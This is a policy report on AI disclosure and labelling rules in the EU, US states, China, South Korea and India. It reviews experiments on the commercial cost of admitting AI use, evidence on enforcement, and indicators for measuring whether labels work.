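Experiments on working platforms could measure more of this. *An Economic Experimental Study on the Impact of AI Tags* (Deng and Qian, 2026), registered in January 2026, is a randomised trial on Zhihu, a large Chinese question-and-answer site. It compares four versions of an AI label with no label and examines whether any loss of credibility changes how users engage with the content. Where the law requires a label, a platform can't hide it from a control group, but it can randomly assign users to see different sizes, positions or wordings and compare what they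 do.

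## Chatbot notices and the cost of admitting AI use

People and companies that disclose their use of AI can lose money or trust. A company may sell less if its chatbot identifies itself as a machine, and a creator may get fewer likes on a labelled video. Many disclosure rules rely on these same people and companies to cooperate.

### California's bot law

The EU has required most chatbots to identify themselves as AI since August 2026, but California introduced a much narrower duty on 1 July 2019. Perkins Coie's *I Am Robot* (2019) describes the California law as the first of its kind in America. The law, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, prohibits using a bot online with the intent to mislead someone about its artificial identity. It applies only if the person using the bot also intends to deceive the other party about the content of the communication,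 in order to encourage a purchase or sale or to influence a vote. Anyone who clearly and conspicuously discloses the bot is not liable.

These conditions exclude many common cases of chatbots posing as people. Suppose a furniture shop's chatbot calls itself Emma and answers questions about a sofa accurately. Customers may believe Emma is a person, but the shop has not deceived them about the sofa, so it has probably not broken the law. The law probably doesn't cover a companion app whose character claims to be human to keep a lonely user talking either, unless the app is also trying to sell something. The law covers only online communication, so it may not apply to a machine that sells by ordinary telephone.

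The law is also hard to enforce. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Siri, Who Are You?* (2018) notes that the law sets no penalty of its own, although prosecutors could seek up to $2,500 per violation under California's unfair competition law. It does not specify who can enforce it or whether a person misled by a bot can sue, according to ABTL (2019), an association of business trial lawyers. Legislators removed provisions that would have required organisations to let users report bots, to investigate the reports within 72 hours and to pass details to the state's attorney general, according to Epiq's *California online bot law*.

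There seem to be no publicly reported enforcement cases. A 2025 bill, AB 410, would have named the officials who could sue, including the attorney general and district attorneys. It would also have covered any account that a reasonable person could take for a human, according to the legislation tracker LegiPlex. The bill stalled in committee in August 2025 (LegiScan, *CA AB410*, 2025).

### Reminders from companion chatbots

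Newer American laws focus on companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing relationship with the user. Twelve states have passed such laws, as Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) report in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*. Those in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All 12 require companies to disclose that the user is talking to AI and to have a procedure for referring users who mention suicide or self-harm to crisis services.

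Most of the laws also require repeated reminders. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) compared 11 of the states before Hawaii's governor signed that state's bill.

| States | Reminders for adults | Reminders for minors |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island | Every three hours | Every three hours |
| Connecticut, Washington | Every three hours | Every hour |
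| California, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon | None required | Every three hours |

Who sees a notice depends on how each state's law is written. California requires the basic disclosure only if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, while Washington always requires it, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026). California's reminders for minors apply only when the company actually knows the user's age, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*, so a 15-year-old who claims to be 19 may never get one. Oregon's law also applies when the company has reason to believe the user is a minor.

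Many heavy users also never reach the three-hour reminder. The Washington State Legislature's bill requires a notice at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues. An adult who talks to a companion chatbot for two hours every night would see the opening notice each time but never a reminder.

Reminders can inform only people who don't realize they are talking to a machine, and there seem to be few of them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,500 people talked to a chatbot that tried to persuade them about a policy. Some saw a label identifying it as AI, others saw a disclosure that it was trying to persuade them, and a control group saw neither. Afterwards, 98% of the control group said they had been talking to an AI chatbot, compared with 99% of those who had seen the AI label. Disclosing the intent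 to persuade, which was less obvious from the chat itself, did make the chatbot less persuasive.

People who signed up for an online experiment may recognise a chatbot faster than people who receive an unexpected message. But users of companion apps have usually chosen to talk to a machine, so they are probably at least as aware that they are talking to one as the participants were.

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in a February 2026 opinion paper that knowing a companion is artificial does not stop people from becoming attached to it. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises the paper. The researchers cite evidence that people confide in chatbots because a machine won't judge or tease them, and confiding tends to deepen attachment. A reminder could therefore strengthen the bond that lawmakers want to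 weaken. It could also distress isolated users by highlighting that their main source of support is not a person, and the researchers warn that in extreme cases it could contribute to suicidal thoughts.

Their paper reports no new experiment, and the possible harms remain untested. The review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* agrees that a single notice may not prevent attachment, but suggests more reminders, including during emotionally charged exchanges. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think reminders are most likely to hurt users at those moments, and want research on when to pause them. A trial could settle this by randomly varying when reminders appear and measuring users' distress and dependence. Reminders sent every three hours, regardless of the conversation's content, follow neither recommendation.

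It is also uncertain how much harm there is for reminders to prevent. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a randomised study in which using a companion chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships. Users who wanted social connection were more likely to treat the chatbot as human-like, and those who did reported larger effects on their dealings with other people. If reminders help anyone, they probably help this smaller group, but nobody has shown that a notice changes how these users see the chatbot.

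### Sales calls and dispatch calls

The best-known evidence that disclosure loses a company business is *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019), a field experiment on more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company. The experiment randomly assigned customers to receive a tightly scripted sales call from either a human worker or a voice chatbot, and varied whether and when the chatbot disclosed what it was.

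Chatbots that did not disclose that they were chatbots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot disclosed this before the conversation, purchases fell by 79.7%, a drop that would turn 100 sales into about 20. Customers who knew were curt, ended the call sooner and thought the chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic, though it used the same kind of script.

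The loss was smaller when the disclosure came later in the call, and also smaller among customers with experience of AI. A company in the EU can't delay the disclosure this way, because the AI Act requires notice by the first interaction.

A larger experiment found a much smaller loss. *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) describes a trial with YunYou Freight, a Chinese company that matches lorry drivers with loads. The company's voice chatbot rang 11,000 drivers to ask whether they could take a particular delivery. It introduced itself to the control group only as the company's dispatcher, while in another group it first said that it was an AI customer service agent.

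Disclosure made drivers 11 percentage points less likely to respond, but it did not significantly change the length of calls or drivers' intention to accept the load. The online appendix by Xu and colleagues also shows how a company can offset the drop in responses. When the disclosed chatbot used hesitations such as "uh" and exclamations such as "super!", drivers responded about as often as in the control group and were 15 percentage points more likely to show an intention to accept. These additions are lawful under a rule that requires only an opening notice, but they may lead a driver who missed that notice to think the caller is human. The disclosed chatbot also called itself "the dispatcher" in the sentence after the notice, which probably added to the confusion.

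Schanke, Burtch and Ray ran experiments with AI voice agents using an investment game, in which one player decides whether to entrust money to a partner who may not return a share of the gains. Disclosing that the partner was an autonomous agent had no detectable effect on trust.

These experiments differ too much to establish that people mind chatbots less than they used to. Buying a financial product from a stranger is a bigger commitment than answering a call about work, and the investment game took place in a controlled setting. The freight experiment is also older than its publication date suggests, because YunYou had adopted the more human-sounding voice by December 2022. Only a new sales trial with a current voice model could show whether anything like the 80% loss remains.

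### What creators and workers lose

Creators who disclose AI use lose some audience engagement, though far less than the chatbot in the sales experiment lost. In *Made with AI*, Carney, Riveros and Tully (2024) compared TikTok posts from before and after the platform required creators to disclose AI-generated content, and also ran online experiments. The version later published in the *Journal of Consumer Research* reports eight experiments, all preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded their plans before collecting the data.

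The TikTok analysis covers 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts. Posts with an AI disclosure received 7 to 8% fewer likes and about 7% less engagement overall, according to *“Made with AI” gets lower engagement*, a summary by the marketing newsletter Science Says. TikTok did not assign its labels at random, so the labelled posts may have differed in other ways. However, the experiments, which controlled what people saw, also found lower engagement.

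Carney and colleagues attributed the effect to a weaker parasocial connection, the one-sided bond that people form with somebody they follow online, and ruled out concerns about quality and a general dislike of AI. Viewers also thought the creator had put in less effort. The difference in connection disappeared when the disclosure named Photoshop's neural filters, a tool that sounded demanding to use.

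Two smaller experiments, with 325 and 371 participants, had similar results. *AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media* compared Instagram profiles whose pictures were labeled human-created, AI-enhanced or AI-generated. Copenhagen Business School's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* reports that people accepted AI more readily as a tool than as the creator, and reacted worst when the content was emotional.

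Workers lose trust. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, hiring managers and investors. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, gives three of the results:

- Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading.
- Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its adverts disclosed AI use.
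- Clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less.

Trust fell even when the disclosure softened the admission by explaining that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed it. A favourable view of technology reduced the loss but did not eliminate it. According to the abstract of Schilke and Reimann's paper, trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, even though employees following a mandate have not chosen to draw attention to their use of AI.

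Trust fell most when somebody else exposed the use of AI. In *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), Schilke and Reimann conclude from this that openness may be the better policy, but their conclusion holds only for people who are reasonably likely to be found out.

### Experiments that found no loss

A study presented at CHI 2025, a conference on how people use computers, tested labels on 911 participants. The labels helped people identify AI-made content but did not significantly change how likely they were to like, comment on or share it, according to Sherlock Communications' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?*. A study of this size can easily miss a loss of 7 or 8% that shows up clearly across a million posts, so it contradicts the TikTok result less than it seems to.

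MediaScience, an advertising research company, tested AI labels on video adverts with 900 Americans in 2026. TV Technology's *Study: AI Labeling Does Not Hurt Video Ad Performance* describes four versions: text in the first three seconds, text in seconds four to six, text throughout, and an icon throughout. None significantly reduced brand choice, liking for the advert or any other measure of performance. Text throughout led to a 36% increase in awareness that AI had made the advert. The icon raised awareness least, although viewers liked that format best.

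MediaScience has an interest in this result because it developed MediaPET.ai, an AI video platform that took part in the study, and advertisers who stop worrying about labels are more likely to buy AI video. The involvement of the Ehrenberg-Bass Institute, a university research centre, gives the study some independence, but the sample was too small to rule out a modest loss. If MediaScience divided the 900 people equally among the four labels and the control group, each group had 180. For a yes-or-no measure near 50%, the margin of error on a difference between two such groups is about 10 percentage points. A fall from 50% to 46%, which is proportionally as large as the loss of likes on TikTok, would normally go undetected.

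The advertising result may still be right. Viewers don't usually feel a personal bond with a carmaker, so an AI label on its advert has less of a connection to damage. If so, a disclosure rule harms an influencer more than it harms a large brand.

### When hiding pays

Whether it pays to hide the use of AI depends on the same comparison as for undeclared advertising, with one addition. A creator who is caught may pay a fine and also lose the trust of followers. Let *c* be the income lost by disclosing, *p* the chance of being caught, *F* the fine and *E* the income lost through exposure. Hiding the use of AI pays whenever

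*p* × (*F* + *E*) < *c*.

Suppose a creator earns €400 from a video and income falls in proportion to likes, so a label that reduces likes by 7.5% costs €30. A creator who hides AI use and is caught would pay a €1,000 fine and lose another €200 from exposure. Hiding it therefore pays if the chance of being caught is below 30 ÷ 1,200, or 2.5%. If nobody enforces the rule, the creator risks only the €200 loss, and hiding pays if the chance of exposure is below 30 ÷ 200, or 15%.

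Companies have a stronger incentive to hide AI use in sales chats. Suppose a company holds 1,000 online sales chats, makes 50 sales at a profit of $100 each, and would lose 80% of those sales by disclosing that it uses a chatbot. Disclosure would cost it $4,000, or $4 per chat. If a court counted each chat as a separate violation of California's law and imposed the maximum penalty of $2,500, hiding the chatbot would pay only if fewer than one chat in 625 led to a penalty. If disclosure reduced sales by only 10%, the threshold would be one in 5,000. The possible penalty is therefore large enough to deter a company even if enforcement is patchy, but not if prosecutors bring no cases.

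Companion-chatbot laws are easier to enforce because users can see that a notice is missing and save the conversation as evidence. From January 2027, users in Oregon will be able to sue for $1,000 per violation, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). But these laws mostly protect people who already know they are talking to AI, while a customer deceived by a secret sales bot has no such evidence and may never suspect it was a bot.

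In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann warn that the loss of trust from disclosing AI use can encourage people to hide it, and penalises those who comply with disclosure rules even when their work is just as good.

### Stigma or useful information

These losses may reflect prejudice against AI. Luo and colleagues favour this explanation for their sales calls because the undisclosed chatbot did as well as proficient workers. Other evidence supports it too. In a medical study quoted by Glessmer (2025), participants rated AI-generated answers as equal to or better than doctors' answers, yet trusted answers more when they were attributed to a doctor. UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma* reports that an AI label reduced trust in news stories by 7 to 14 percentage points, whether the stories were true or false. Science Says adds that people find AI more acceptable when they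 use it themselves than when others do.

The other interpretation is that people are using information they value. A follower who likes a creator's videos partly for the work behind them has a good reason to care that a program did the work, even if they look the same. A student may want a professor's judgement as well as an accurate mark. Surveys suggest the public wants to know. Sherlock Communications cites an Ipsos poll in which 79% of respondents across 30 countries agreed that companies should have to disclose their use of AI. On this view, an effective disclosure rule would cause likes or sales to fall, just as restaurants with a C hygiene grade lost customers in Los Angeles.

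The sales experiment doesn't show whether disclosure helps customers, even for chatbots, because it measured purchases and not whether customers were better off. Some people may have bought loans or investments that suited them from the undisclosed chatbot, while others may have been talked into unsuitable ones. Disclosure protected customers if it mainly discouraged the unsuitable purchases.

Prejudice is the better explanation when people want only an accurate result and the label lowers their trust in good and bad work equally. When they care who made something and how, the better explanation is that the label gives them information they value. The TikTok study fits this second explanation because the loss depended on perceived effort and connection. Schilke and Reimann's results probably include some of both. In their follow-up research, disclosure made people seem less committed to their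 work and less authentic. That may be a fair inference about somebody who handed a whole task to ChatGPT, but it is unfair to somebody who spent hours checking the result.

More specific disclosures could reduce this unfairness, though the evidence is mixed. Naming a demanding tool helped creators, but saying that a human had reviewed the work did not restore trust in workers. The EU's standard "AI" icon does not indicate effort, so whoever publishes the content decides whether to explain the work involved.

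## Labelling mandates in China, South Korea, India and US states

China has the longest-running general mandate to label AI content. Its labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025, eleven months before the EU's transparency duties. They apply to companies that make AI tools, social platforms and the people who post on them. South Korea, India, California and New York have since introduced narrower rules. Those in South Korea and California apply mainly to AI companies, India's to platforms and New York's to advertisers.

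### What China's measures require

China's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (English text from AGORA, 2025) require both visible and hidden labels. If someone uses a chatbot to make a realistic video of a flooded street, the chatbot's provider must put a visible label on the opening frame or around the player. The provider must also add a hidden label to the file's metadata, with the company's name or code and a reference number for the video. All AI-generated content must carry the hidden label, but the visible one is required only when the content might confuse the public. The measures encourage invisible watermarks but do not require them.

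The person who posts the video must declare that AI made it. The platform must check the upload in any case, and what it tells viewers depends on what it finds:

- If the metadata contains a hidden label, the platform states that the video is AI-generated.
- If there is no hidden label but the poster has declared the use of AI, the platform says the video may be AI-generated.
- If there is neither, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI, it says it suspects that the video is AI-generated.

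In all three cases the platform adds its own name or code to the metadata, so an investigator can later see which platforms the file has passed through. Oddly, an honest poster whose file has lost its metadata gets the vague "may be" wording, even though the poster knows whether AI generated it.

App stores must ask developers whether an app generates content with AI and check its labelling documents. Nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or supply tools for doing so. The measures set no fines and leave punishment to other laws.

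A mandatory technical standard, GB 45438-2025, took effect on the same day, and Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* translates it in full. The height of label text on a picture or video must be at least 5% of the length of the shortest side, and a video label must stay on screen for at least two seconds. On a phone video 1,080 pixels wide, the characters must be at least 54 pixels high. The EU's rules contain no comparable numerical requirements.

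The weakest part of the design is an exception in Article 9. A provider may supply output without a visible label to a user who asks for it, as long as the user agreement sets out the user's duty to label and the provider keeps logs for at least six months. The hidden label must stay, but it is metadata, so a user who takes a screenshot of the output gets a picture with no mark at all, unless the provider has voluntarily added a watermark. The EU's Code of Practice guards against this because it calls for a watermark as well as metadata.

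### What the official counts measure

According to official figures in Xinhua's *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026), by early 2026 the main AI services had labelled more than 150 billion items, and leading social platforms had put on-screen notices on more than 220 million. In September the Beijing regulator reported that 68 companies in the city had labelled 597 billion items at generation and more than 800 million in distribution (MLex's *Douyin, Weibo among 68 Chinese tech companies adopting dual AI labels* (2026)).

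These figures are good evidence that companies have built labelling systems. They don't show how much AI content reaches viewers without a label, because nobody has counted the unlabelled items. The larger of the two Beijing numbers is about 750 times the smaller, but it includes text, and most chatbot replies are never shared outside the chat, so the gap doesn't mean that platforms miss nearly all AI content. If the larger number covers the first year, it comes to roughly three items a day for each of the 515 million people who were using generative AI in China in mid-2025, which is about what ordinary use would produce.

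Counts of removals are even harder to interpret because the campaigns that produce them cover many offences at once. In February 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, announced penalties against 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items. TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content* (2026) lists fabricated stories and impersonation of public figures among the violations. Labels would probably not have made those lawful.

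A bigger campaign against AI misuse began in April. Its first phase removed more than six million items and dealt with 14,000 AI products, according to state news agency 新华社's *整治AI应用乱象 专项行动已处置账号2.6万余个* (2026). Poor labelling was one target, alongside unregistered models and the deliberate poisoning of AI data. The second phase removed another 5.61 million items and penalised 49,000 accounts, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The regulator's own notice, reprinted in 中国网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026), describes seven kinds of example case, none of them specifically about missing labels. They include AI parodies of classic novels, fake disaster footage and software that runs social media accounts for their owners.

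The clearest enforcement of the labelling rules themselves came in late April 2026, when the CAC found that the video editor CapCut, the companion app Maoxiang and the image and video generator Dreamina had not labelled AI content properly. All three belong to ByteDance, TikTok's owner. TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI generated content* (2026) reports regulatory interviews, orders to fix the problem, formal warnings and stricter accountability for the staff responsible, but mentions no fine.

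The CAC has also tried to make users disclose more about what they post. In March, six large platforms reviewed old uploads and added or corrected labels on about 600,000 videos, according to China Daily (2026). In May, the regulator ordered every platform to make labelling a compulsory step before publishing a short video (Xinhua, *China mandates content labeling for short videos*, 2026). Users must pick one of six options: fictional content, AI-generated content, marketing, reposted material, personal opinion, or no label needed.

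A month later, reporters from the state broadcaster tried to post on 12 platforms. *六类标注必选其一 短视频溯源监管再加码* (央视新闻, 2026) reports that ten enforced the step, while the shopping site JD and Baidu's publishing service Baijiahao let the reporters publish with one click. All 12 had been testing labelling tools for the regulator since March, so the two failures suggest that smaller platforms may have done worse. Users can also complete the step by choosing a misleading label. A forger can choose "no label needed", which viewers never see, and the maker of an AI-generated advert can choose "marketing", even though the labelling measures still require an AI declaration.

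### Is anybody deceived less often?

The February report by Xinhua, China's state news agency, cites researchers at Xi'an Jiaotong University who say that users' scepticism towards unfamiliar content has risen by nearly 40% since the rules took effect. The report doesn't explain how they measured this or what they compared it with. Even if the figure is accurate, greater scepticism is an improvement only if people doubt fake items more than real ones. Scepticism might also have risen without the rules, since the number of generative AI users in China nearly doubled in the first half of 2025.

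The same researchers say that in one cross-border investigation of AI-made fake news, hidden labels cut the time needed to trace responsibility from an average of 72 hours to 12. One case compared with an average is weak evidence, but the claim is plausible because the metadata names the generator and each platform adds its own code. Traceability is the disclosure goal that China's measures are most likely to achieve, at least against people who leave the metadata in place.

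Independent evidence on compliance is less favourable. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, the Oxford China Policy Lab's review of almost ten months under the measures, found that clearly AI-made videos were still circulating without labels on WeChat and Rednote (Xiaohongshu) in early June, after several campaigns. This is one researcher's observation, with no estimate of how often labels were missing. Nobody seems to have published a test of Chinese platforms like the upload test Indicator ran on Western ones.

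OCPL also reports that one campaign removed 960,000 items of all kinds in two months, or about 16,000 a day, while Chinese users upload more than 130 million videos daily. That is about one removal for every 8,000 uploads. The ratio shows that the authorities can't police labels by removal alone, though it doesn't measure failure, since most uploads break no rule. OCPL argues that the regulator isn't trying to remove every violation, but tolerates some non-compliance and uses periodic campaigns to stop it growing.

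Commercial incentives affect how companies label AI output. ByteDance's Dreamina puts visible watermarks on free users' output but not on premium subscribers', in effect selling the exemption in Article 9. The overseas version of ByteDance's video generator Seedance 2.0 leaves visible watermarks off by default, and people in China can reach it through a VPN. ChinaTalk's *Seedance, Kling and the Chinese AI Video Ecosystem* notes that people were praising Seedance for its watermark-free downloads the same week the CAC announced its February crackdown.

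Sellers in China openly advertise tools and services for removing AI labels, despite the ban. Xinhua's reporters found basic tools for 9.9 yuan (about $1.40) and custom services for thousands of yuan. According to OCPL, some AI companies' own "watermark removal" features can also remove the labels those companies are required to add.

Once the marks are gone, the platform has to judge content by its appearance. OCPL cites commercial detectors that identified 91% of fully AI-generated images but only 55% of real photographs with an AI-altered part. Jiemian's *China enforces AI labeling rules as deepfakes proliferate* reports complaints of the opposite error from creators, who say platforms flagged their paintings, articles and videos as AI-made and then restricted or removed them. Some digital artists now livestream themselves at work to prove they drew the picture. OCPL suspects that missed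 AI content and false flags make each other worse, because people who expect a false flag look for ways to avoid detection.

China's rules specify the height of a label's lettering but set no standard for how much AI content a platform must catch or how often it may be wrong. A platform can therefore meet the lettering requirement and still detect AI content poorly, even though accurate detection matters more to viewers.

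There is little evidence on how audiences react. In *The Impact of AIGC Disclosure Policy on Video Consumption and User Engagement*, Li, Dang and colleagues (2025) report preliminary findings that plays and likes for AI videos fell after a disclosure policy began, but that labelled AI videos got more engagement than unlabelled ones. They haven't yet ruled out other explanations, such as more popular creators being more willing to use labels, and engagement doesn't measure whether viewers were deceived.

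### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026. It requires businesses that develop AI, or offer products and services built on it, to tell users in advance that a service uses generative AI and to mark its output as AI-generated. If the output could pass for real, they must label it in a way that users can clearly recognise, with more freedom for artistic works. For other output, a machine-readable mark is enough if the service also tells the user about it. Services that are obviously AI are exempt, as is AI that a business uses only internally.

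Failing to give the advance notice can bring a fine of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000). The government said it would impose no fines for at least the first year, so the law has so far relied on guidance and voluntary compliance.

South Korea's AI Basic Act places no duty on ordinary users or on platforms that only host their posts. Someone who makes a deepfake with a compliant app, crops out the label and posts it has not broken this law, though other laws may apply. Labelling is therefore most likely to fail when content leaves the service that made it.

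### India

India places labelling duties on platforms through an amendment to its information technology rules, in force since 20 February 2026. The amendment covers "synthetically generated information", meaning realistic audio and visual content that people would probably take for a real person or event. It does not cover text, and it exempts routine editing and the good-faith preparation of documents or teaching material. Services that let people create covered content must label it prominently and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata with a unique identifier. The government dropped an earlier proposal to make the label fill at least 10% of the picture.

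Social media companies with more than five million registered users in India must also ask uploaders to declare whether their content is synthetic, use technical tools to check the answer, and label the content if it is. A company that knowingly allows unlabelled synthetic content can lose its "safe harbour", the legal protection from liability for what users post. For a large platform, this could be far more serious than a fixed fine, because it could then be sued or prosecuted over individual posts.

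The same amendment cut the time platforms have to remove unlawful content after an official order from 36 hours to three. With so little time, the safest course for a platform is to label or remove anything doubtful. India's design is therefore more likely than Korea's to fail through false labels and hasty removals, but nobody has published figures on either. The reliability of declarations also depends on the people who make them. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) points out that identical AI content can draw very different engagement depending on whether its creator discloses it, a platform exposes it or it stays hidden.

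### California and New York

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026, after the legislature postponed it from January. It applies to image, video and audio generators with more than a million monthly users, and does not cover text. Each provider must embed a hidden disclosure that names the company, the system and the time of creation, and must offer users an optional visible label. It must also give the public a free tool for detecting content made by its system. Providers of games, films and other experiences that contain no user-generated content are exempt.

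The amended law extends to platforms and device makers in stages. From 1 January 2027, large platforms must read provenance records, show users what they contain, and not knowingly remove them. From 2028, makers of cameras, phones and recorders must give buyers the option of adding a provenance record to what they capture. No other law described here puts a duty on device makers. This duty is useful because it lets photographers prove that a picture is real without anyone having to detect fakes.

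Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that, of the six companies found to have a public detector in August, only one had a detector that recognised every image from the company's own generator. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A company that went a year without a detector would owe about $1.8 million if a court counted one violation a day, which is a small sum for the largest providers. The state attorney general, city attorneys and county counsels can sue, but private citizens can't.

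The visible label is optional in California. Without it, viewers learn that content is AI-generated only if a platform displays the hidden disclosure or they check for it themselves. Until the platform duty begins, disclosure is most likely to fail at upload, when platforms have routinely discarded provenance records.

New York's law is much narrower. Since 9 June 2026, anyone who produces or creates an advertisement must conspicuously disclose any "synthetic performer", an AI-made figure that looks like a human performer but isn't a recognisable real person. The duty applies only if they actually know the performer is synthetic. The law does not cover audio adverts, the use of AI only to translate a real performer's words, or adverts for films and games that use the figure in the same way as the work itself. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one.

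These sums are small for a national advertiser, but advertisers may also lose little by disclosing, since MediaScience's test of video adverts found no significant loss from an AI label. Detecting violations is the harder problem, because a viewer can't tell that a convincing actor doesn't exist, and a brand that receives a finished commercial from its agency may not know either. It is unclear whether any authority has yet imposed a penalty under the Indian, Californian or New York rules.

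### The designs compared

| | China | South Korea | India | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty on the generator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, above 1 million monthly users | No |
| Duty on the poster | Yes | No | Must declare on large platforms | No | Advertisers only |
| Duty on the platform | Yes | No | Yes | From 2027 | No |
| Duty on the device maker | No | No | No | From 2028 | No |
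| Visible label | If content may confuse people | If content looks real | Yes | User's choice | Yes |
| Hidden mark | Yes, in metadata | Allowed for less realistic output | Yes, where feasible | Yes | No |
| Public detector | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Penalty | Under other laws | Up to 30 million won | Loss of legal immunity | $5,000 per violation per day | $1,000, then $5,000 |

A labelling law that covers more parties isn't necessarily stronger. China's rules bind nearly everyone, which gives each fake several chances to be labelled, but the final check is software that classifies files by their appearance and can wrongly flag genuine ones. A law that binds only generators avoids most of these false accusations but misses any file that has lost its mark.

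### Comparisons worth making

California's timetable allows an unusually clean test. Researchers could upload the same signed files to the same platforms in December 2026 and February 2027, and check each time whether the records survive and whether viewers see them. Platforms too small for the law to cover could serve as a comparison group, showing how much practice was changing anyway. Users outside California couldn't serve that purpose if the large platforms changed their software worldwide.

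South Korea could show whether fines increase compliance. Its labelling duties have applied since January 2026, but businesses can't be fined until January 2027 at the earliest. If they label much more after that, voluntary compliance was weak. If little changes, either most had already complied or a fine of $20,000 doesn't worry them. An audit of labels before fines begin would help to tell which.

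ByteDance provides a rougher comparison because it sells similar products under different laws. Its video tools put visible marks on free users' output in China, where the law requires them, while Seedance left them off by default abroad. The products differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that the mandate changes what a generator does by default. The comparison doesn't show whether Chinese viewers are fooled less often.

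Regional differences in enforcement within China probably don't create another natural experiment. Beijing's regulator pushed platforms to upgrade their review systems, while Shanghai's pressed them to audit themselves. But people in Shanghai watch videos on platforms that Beijing supervises, so comparing residents of the two cities would reveal very little. Comparing platforms under different regulators would make more sense if they host similar content.

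Ranking whole countries by their results is much less reliable. China uses the same staff, software and campaigns for labelling and censorship. The authorities that remove unlabelled deepfakes also remove "feudal superstition" and unflattering versions of classic novels, and the government decides what counts as false information. A high removal count may reflect better detection, more fakes or a wider definition of what is forbidden. Investigators can use the same hidden codes to trace fraudsters or dissidents, so faster tracing is not entirely a success. Surveys are also less reliable where people may hesitate to say they doubt official news.

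Chinese platforms answer to a regulator that can summon their managers and order changes within weeks. American platforms can challenge a labelling law in court, where the constitution limits the government's power to compel speech. India's largest platforms are mostly foreign companies that may be held liable for their users' posts. A rule that works in one of these countries may therefore fail in another, even with the same wording.

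## What regulators should measure

To find out whether a disclosure rule works, a regulator needs to measure each step between the AI tool and the outcome. Otherwise, if the results are disappointing, the regulator won't know whether to fix a weak watermark, a careless platform or a label that nobody reads.

### Eight indicators

| Indicator | Formula | Data source and collector | How it could be gamed |
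|---|---|---|---|
| Marking rate | Marked AI items ÷ all AI items that generators produce | Test prompts, weighted by companies' usage figures; the EU's AI Office and national authorities | A company marks everything only for accounts it recognises as testers |
| Survival rate | Test posts with a readable mark after posting ÷ marked test posts uploaded | Files that testers upload and download again; regulators or researchers | A company lobbies for tests with only mild edits |
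| Coverage | Labelled AI posts ÷ all AI posts | Test uploads and random samples of feeds; regulators or researchers | A platform puts the label in a description that few people open |
| Label accuracy | Labelled posts that are AI-made ÷ all labelled posts | Random samples of labelled posts; regulators, with platforms' appeal records | A platform labels only the most obvious cases |
| Noticing and understanding | People who recall a label and explain it correctly ÷ people who saw it | Surveys after people scroll through a realistic feed; a survey company hired by the regulator | The survey shows a single post with a large label |
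| Discernment | Average belief in authentic items − average belief in fabricated items | Surveys with embedded experiments; universities or statistical offices | The survey uses crude fakes |
| Trust in genuine unlabelled material | Average belief in genuine unlabelled items when other items carry labels − average belief in the same items when none do | The same surveys | A platform tells users that "no label" means "real" |
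| Impersonation fraud | Victims of AI impersonation ÷ adults surveyed | Yearly victim surveys, checked against police and bank records; statistical offices | An authority counts only cases where it can prove the use of AI |

This set of indicators is a synthesis proposed here, and no law prescribes it. Researchers already use versions of most of the indicators. The new parts are the formula for impersonation fraud, the use of label accuracy in platform audits, and the weighting of the marking rate by output.

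Weighting compliance by output matters because some generators produce far more images than others. Suppose one generator makes 90% of a country's AI images and marks all of them, while nine small ones make the rest and mark none. Then 90% of the images carry a mark, even though only one generator in ten complies.

When measuring coverage, regulators should count only labels that viewers can see without opening a menu. In the Code of Practice, Bontcheva and colleagues similarly ask deployers for labels that people recognise immediately without having to do anything. Regulators should measure coverage in both test uploads and real feeds. High coverage in uploads but low in feeds, as in the September 2026 audit, suggests that marks are missing or lost before the platform checks the file. If coverage is low in both, the platform is probably at fault.

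While designing its icon, the European Commission tested whether people noticed and understood it. Bontcheva and colleagues report that people in several member states noticed and understood an icon significantly better when it included a word such as "modified", yet the Code leaves that word optional. People pay more attention to an icon when they are judging it in a test than when they are scrolling through a feed, so a regulator should have participants scroll through a feed and ask about the label only afterwards.

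Regulators should measure discernment, the gap between people's belief in authentic items and their belief in fabricated ones, because it shows whether labels help people tell real from fake or just make them doubt everything. Suppose labels lower belief in fabricated items from 40 to 30 on a 100-point scale, but also lower belief in authentic items from 70 to 60. The gap is 30 points with or without labels, so the labels haven't improved people's judgement.

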